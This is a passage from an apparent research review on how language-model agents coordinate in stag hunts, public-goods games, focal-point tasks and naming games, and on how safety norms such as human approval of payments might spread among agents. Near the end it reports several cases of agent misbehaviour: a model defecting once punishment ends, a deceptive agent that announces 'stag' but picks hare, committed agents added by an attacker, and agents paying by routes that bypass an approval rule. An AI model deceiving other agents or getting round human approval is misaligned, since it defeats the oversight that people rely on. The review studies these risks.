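| **Madmoun and Lahlou, stag hunt** | Four different models | 67% | 0% cooperation |

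The payoffs can't explain these results, because the groups that failed completely needed the least trust. The make-up of the groups is a more plausible explanation. Madmoun and Lahlou compared two kinds of group that faced the same payoffs, and they suggest that models from the same family share habits that help them coordinate.

A simpler reason may be that a mixed group is more likely to include a model that plays safe. Suppose that one of the four families always picks hare. Every group that contains all four families will then fail. If the experimenters instead draw two families at random, about half of the groups will succeed, because half of the possible pairs leave out the family that picks hare. When a two-family group fails, two players earn 9 points each over the three rounds and two earn nothing. The average across all two-family groups would be about 17 points, close to the 17.9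 that Madmoun and Lahlou report for the pairs. Other patterns of play could produce similar numbers.

Copies of a model tend to make the same choice in a stag hunt, but whether they reach the better outcome depends on the model. If a model picks stag 99% of the time, ten copies of it will all pick stag about 90% of the time, even if none of them knows that the others are copies. If the model prefers hare, the copies will tend to reach the worse outcome together.

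Newer models also do well when grouped with copies of themselves, though in an easier game. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, in a stag hunt that paid 4 for a successful stag and 2 for hare. In the main version, stag succeeded if only three of the five players picked it. At least three did in 97% of rounds, even though the experimenters reversed one player's choice before the others saw it. But the players moved in turn and saw the earlier moves, so this was not silent coordination.

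The prompts may also have caused the contrast. Kumar and colleagues told agents that the best outcome for everyone was for all players to choose 10, and that this required trust. Madmoun and Lahlou also identified the best collective outcome, but they described hare as safe and told each agent to care only about its own score. Minor wording changes made no credible difference in Kumar and colleagues' games, but changes that affect what agents think about one another can have a large effect.

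El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found such an effect in the same four-player stag hunt with one-word messages. In some groups, each agent received messages only from its two neighbours. When the prompt mentioned this limit, all four agents picked stag in 5% of rounds. When the prompt left it out, they did so in every round, although they received no more messages. El Mir and colleagues think mentioning the limit led the agents to treat players whose messages they couldn't see as a risk.

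The second prompt also left out the number of players, which may have caused part of the difference, since success rose from 70% to 100% even in groups where everyone received every message. Even so, agents can have enough information to coordinate and still fail because of how a prompt describes their situation.

Models' training data also includes a great deal about these games. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models reproduce textbook solutions to well-known games instead of working them out. But textbooks describe two equilibria of the stag hunt and many of the weakest-link game, so familiarity alone doesn't predict which one the models will choose. The most useful test would give the same game and prompt to mixed groups of models and to groups made up of copies of each member.

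### Developers and generations

A mixed group may include models from several companies or several generations from one company. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models played copies of themselves, one another and simple programs with fixed strategies. The options had neutral labels such as "J" and "F", which made it harder for the models to recognise a game by its name.

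In coordination games the models were fairly similar, with coordination rates between 62% and 85%. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions of the dilemma. A model's cooperation rate was more closely related to its developer than to its size or generation. For example, Anthropic's four most capable models in the study all had rates between 69% and 71.5%.

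Cooperation also changed between model generations, though not always in the same direction. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline at OpenAI may be limited to its small models. Still, a company that replaced a small model with its successor could end up with far less cooperative agents.

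Models with similar average cooperation rates can also cooperate for different reasons. Over ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, when nobody could punish it afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. The threat of future punishment might be enough to keep Gemini 3 Pro to a rule, but only while the threat lasts.

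Models from different developers may still fail to coordinate with one another despite their similar coordination rates, because two models could each match their own copies 80% of the time by settling on different options. The rates are also averages over several games, so a model with a high rate could still fail in the games that require the most trust.

### Too much switching

Players who can't talk have to learn from the results of earlier rounds, and language models often react to them too strongly. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared models with people in a game where each player picks a number and the group succeeds when the picks add up to a hidden number. After each round, the players learn either whether their total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was, but they never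 see one another's picks. The groups had between 2 and 17 players and up to 15 rounds to succeed.

The table shows the average number of rounds that groups of two or three needed, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds. The copies in the table reasoned step by step before choosing.

| Group | Told the exact error | Told only "too high" or "too low" |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| **Copies of DeepSeek-V3.1** | 5.0 | 6.7 |
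| **Copies of Llama 3.3** | 10.3 | 7.2 |
| **Mixed models** | 13.8 | 8.4 |

Models did better than people in some of these conditions, but more information helped people much more than it helped models, and it badly hurt mixed-model groups. Larger mixed-model groups that knew the exact error used all 15 rounds every time.

Suppose three players' total is 30 too high. They would succeed if each cut their number by 10. If each cuts it by 30, the total falls by 90 and ends up 60 too low, and they may overcorrect in the other direction in the next round. Groups of models changed their total by an average of about 1.4 for every 1 they were off, compared with 0.8 for people.

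Models also changed their numbers more often than people did, with both kinds of feedback. When players knew the exact error, 19% of those in the largest human groups kept the same number for the whole game, which made it easier for the others to correct the group's total. No model did this. People also improved from one game to the next, while most models improved little or not at all.

Players in this game can succeed with different numbers, so it doesn't test whether they can all settle on the same choice. But the switching could also be a problem in a stag hunt, where a good precedent lasts only if players keep following it. Maini and colleagues reduced the switching by training a model to change its number less often. The models they compared with people, which included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, are well behind the best available in December 2026.

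### What stands out to a model

Models can also use focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the pick, guess and coordinate tasks that Bardsley and colleagues had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

The models often did as well as people. Their advantage was largest when they were just picking and shrank when they were trying to match. This suggests that some of their success comes from having similar habits rather than from working out what a partner will choose. When trying to match, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

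Aharon and colleagues attribute the failures to the models missing cultural cues that people notice. On the Nottingham questions, the model they analysed most closely tended to choose central options, while people used a wider range of cues.

Aharon and colleagues tested two OpenAI models at different reasoning settings. Performance did not clearly improve at the higher settings and sometimes declined. The larger model often produced a long argument and then picked the first option on the list. Picking the first option can't help the players coordinate if the partner sees the same options in a different order.

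A short instruction to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans worked better. With it, the models Aharon and colleagues tested matched or exceeded human performance on both sets of questions. Asking for the most salient option had little effect. Models from the same family also coordinated better than a mixed group, which fits the stag-hunt results.

They also tested the two OpenAI models in a bargaining game with partly conflicting interests. Two players divided discs on a board without talking, and both lost money on any disc they disagreed about. Each model was paired with recorded human choices. With the larger model, the people would have earned 32 on average and the model 28.5. With the smaller model, the model would have earned the same, but the people's average would have fallen to 19. An agent can therefore do well for its owner while coordinating poorly with the people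 it deals with.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Researchers use the *naming game* to study how a larger population settles on a convention. Agents meet in pairs, and each proposes a name for the same thing. They earn points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent meetings, and the rules don't reward the population as a whole for agreeing.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran this game with language models. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) summarises their main results: the populations settled on shared names without central direction and showed collective biases that the individual agents did not have. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) illustrates the process with 24 copies of GPT-4o and three possible names. A population can reach agreement even if no agent begins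 with a favourite, so chance can decide which name wins, though it matters less in larger populations.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a simple model in which a group can be biased even when its members are not. In each meeting between two agents, one says a name it knows, either A or B. If the other agent also knows that name, both forget any alternative. Otherwise, the other agent learns it. An agent that knows both names says A with a fixed probability.

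Suppose this probability is 60%, and half the agents start with A and half with B. At first, each name spreads equally fast to agents with only the other name in memory. But agents with both names in memory say A more often, so more pairs settle on A than on B. Agents with only A in memory then outnumber those with only B, which makes A spread faster still, until nearly all the agents use it. Testing the agents before their first meeting would have shown no preference, because the preference appears only in agents that have encountered both names. A safety test of one agent alone could miss a bias like this.

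Ashery and colleagues also found that a minority of *committed agents*, which always use the same name whatever the others do, could move the population to a new convention. Some populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned the weaker of two conventions without any committed agents, because the collective bias against it was so strong. *Indirect tipping* (2026) treats the influence of committed agents as a security problem, since an attacker could add them.

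Critics objected that the models might be repeating outcomes of similar experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that a population following a memorised script would not have changed course when committed agents joined. This is a good answer to the claim that the models memorised which name should win. It doesn't rule out that they learned from text the general strategy of matching others, but people also learn much of their strategy from others.

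### Where agents' safety norms could come from

Suppose agents from several companies trade with one another, and the safe practice is to ask a person before making any irreversible payment. Agents could pick up this practice from one another, developers could train them to follow it, the companies that use them could put it in their instructions, or the payment system could refuse any payment that no person had approved.

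The naming game is evidence only about the first of these, and it leaves out the main difficulty. Both names are equally good and neither has a drawback, whereas an agent that asks a person loses time. If asking is worthwhile only when the other agents ask too, the agents are in a stag hunt, and mixed groups may fail without messages. If an agent gains by not asking while the rest ask, they are in a dilemma, and learning from one another may make things worse.

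In Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game with ten copies of one model, the group earned most when agents couldn't see one another's past contributions, because seeing them mainly spread low contributions. In this game and two others where private and common interests conflicted, groups split into two clusters whose members mostly watched each other earned 13% to 33% less than groups under the best arrangement. Transparency among agents therefore helps a safety rule spread if they are already inclined to follow it, but can help undermine the rule if they aren't.

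Agents can also form norms and enforce them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulations in which agents that could talk developed *metanorms*, or norms about punishing those who fail to punish rule-breakers. But the researchers controlled the agents' personality traits, such as vengefulness, and a company might not want vengeful agents to make its payments.

Training can make an agent follow a rule whatever the others do, so the rule doesn't depend on a good precedent. Affonso's results suggest that training strongly influences how cooperative a model is, although developers differ in other ways too. They also show that this tendency can disappear in the next version. If the payment agents ask a person only because of their training, an update to a popular model could change the behaviour of many of them on the same day.

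Instructions from the company that uses an agent can also strongly affect its behaviour, but in ways that are hard to predict. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments, agents received written lessons before playing ten rounds of a public-goods game with punishment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, had written the lessons by summarising earlier games in which cooperation had broken down. Agents with these lessons earned an average of 154 tokens, compared with 212 for agents that had played no earlier games. Agents that played the same earlier games but received only neutral advice earned 251. The lessons acted as a precedent that did not suit the new game.

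A rule in the payment system doesn't require agents to trust one another, because an agent can't make the payment without approval. But the rule covers only actions that pass through the system, and agents may find another way to pay. A protocol could also let agents announce their plans. Announcements solved Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, but El Mir and colleagues found that they are easy to abuse. When the researchers added one agent that always announced "stag" but picked hare, the share of other agents picking stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second.

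Using copies of one model would make agents' behaviour more uniform, but it would also make them more likely to fail together. If each of ten agents has a 1% chance of ignoring the rule and their failures are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one ignores it. If all ten are copies with the same blind spot, that chance could be as low as 1%, but all ten would ignore the rule at once. Copies are therefore safer if one careless agent is enough to cause a disaster, but more dangerous if agents that fail independently could catch each other's mistakes.

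These experiments test names, numbers and points rather than safety rules, and good play in a game may not predict behaviour at work. Kumar and colleagues also had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that had chosen higher effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were no longer the strongest available by December 2026, and the clearest failure of silent coordination involved models from 2024. Cooperation changed a lot between generations, so current models may behave differently.

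Even a test with a real safety rule could mislead if it recorded only what the agents did. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers also need to measure what agents expect of one another. Payment agents in one population might all check with a person out of trained habit, while those in another might do so because each expects the others to. The two populations would behave the same until new agents arrived that didn't check. The first would probably carry on as before, but the practice could collapse in the second.
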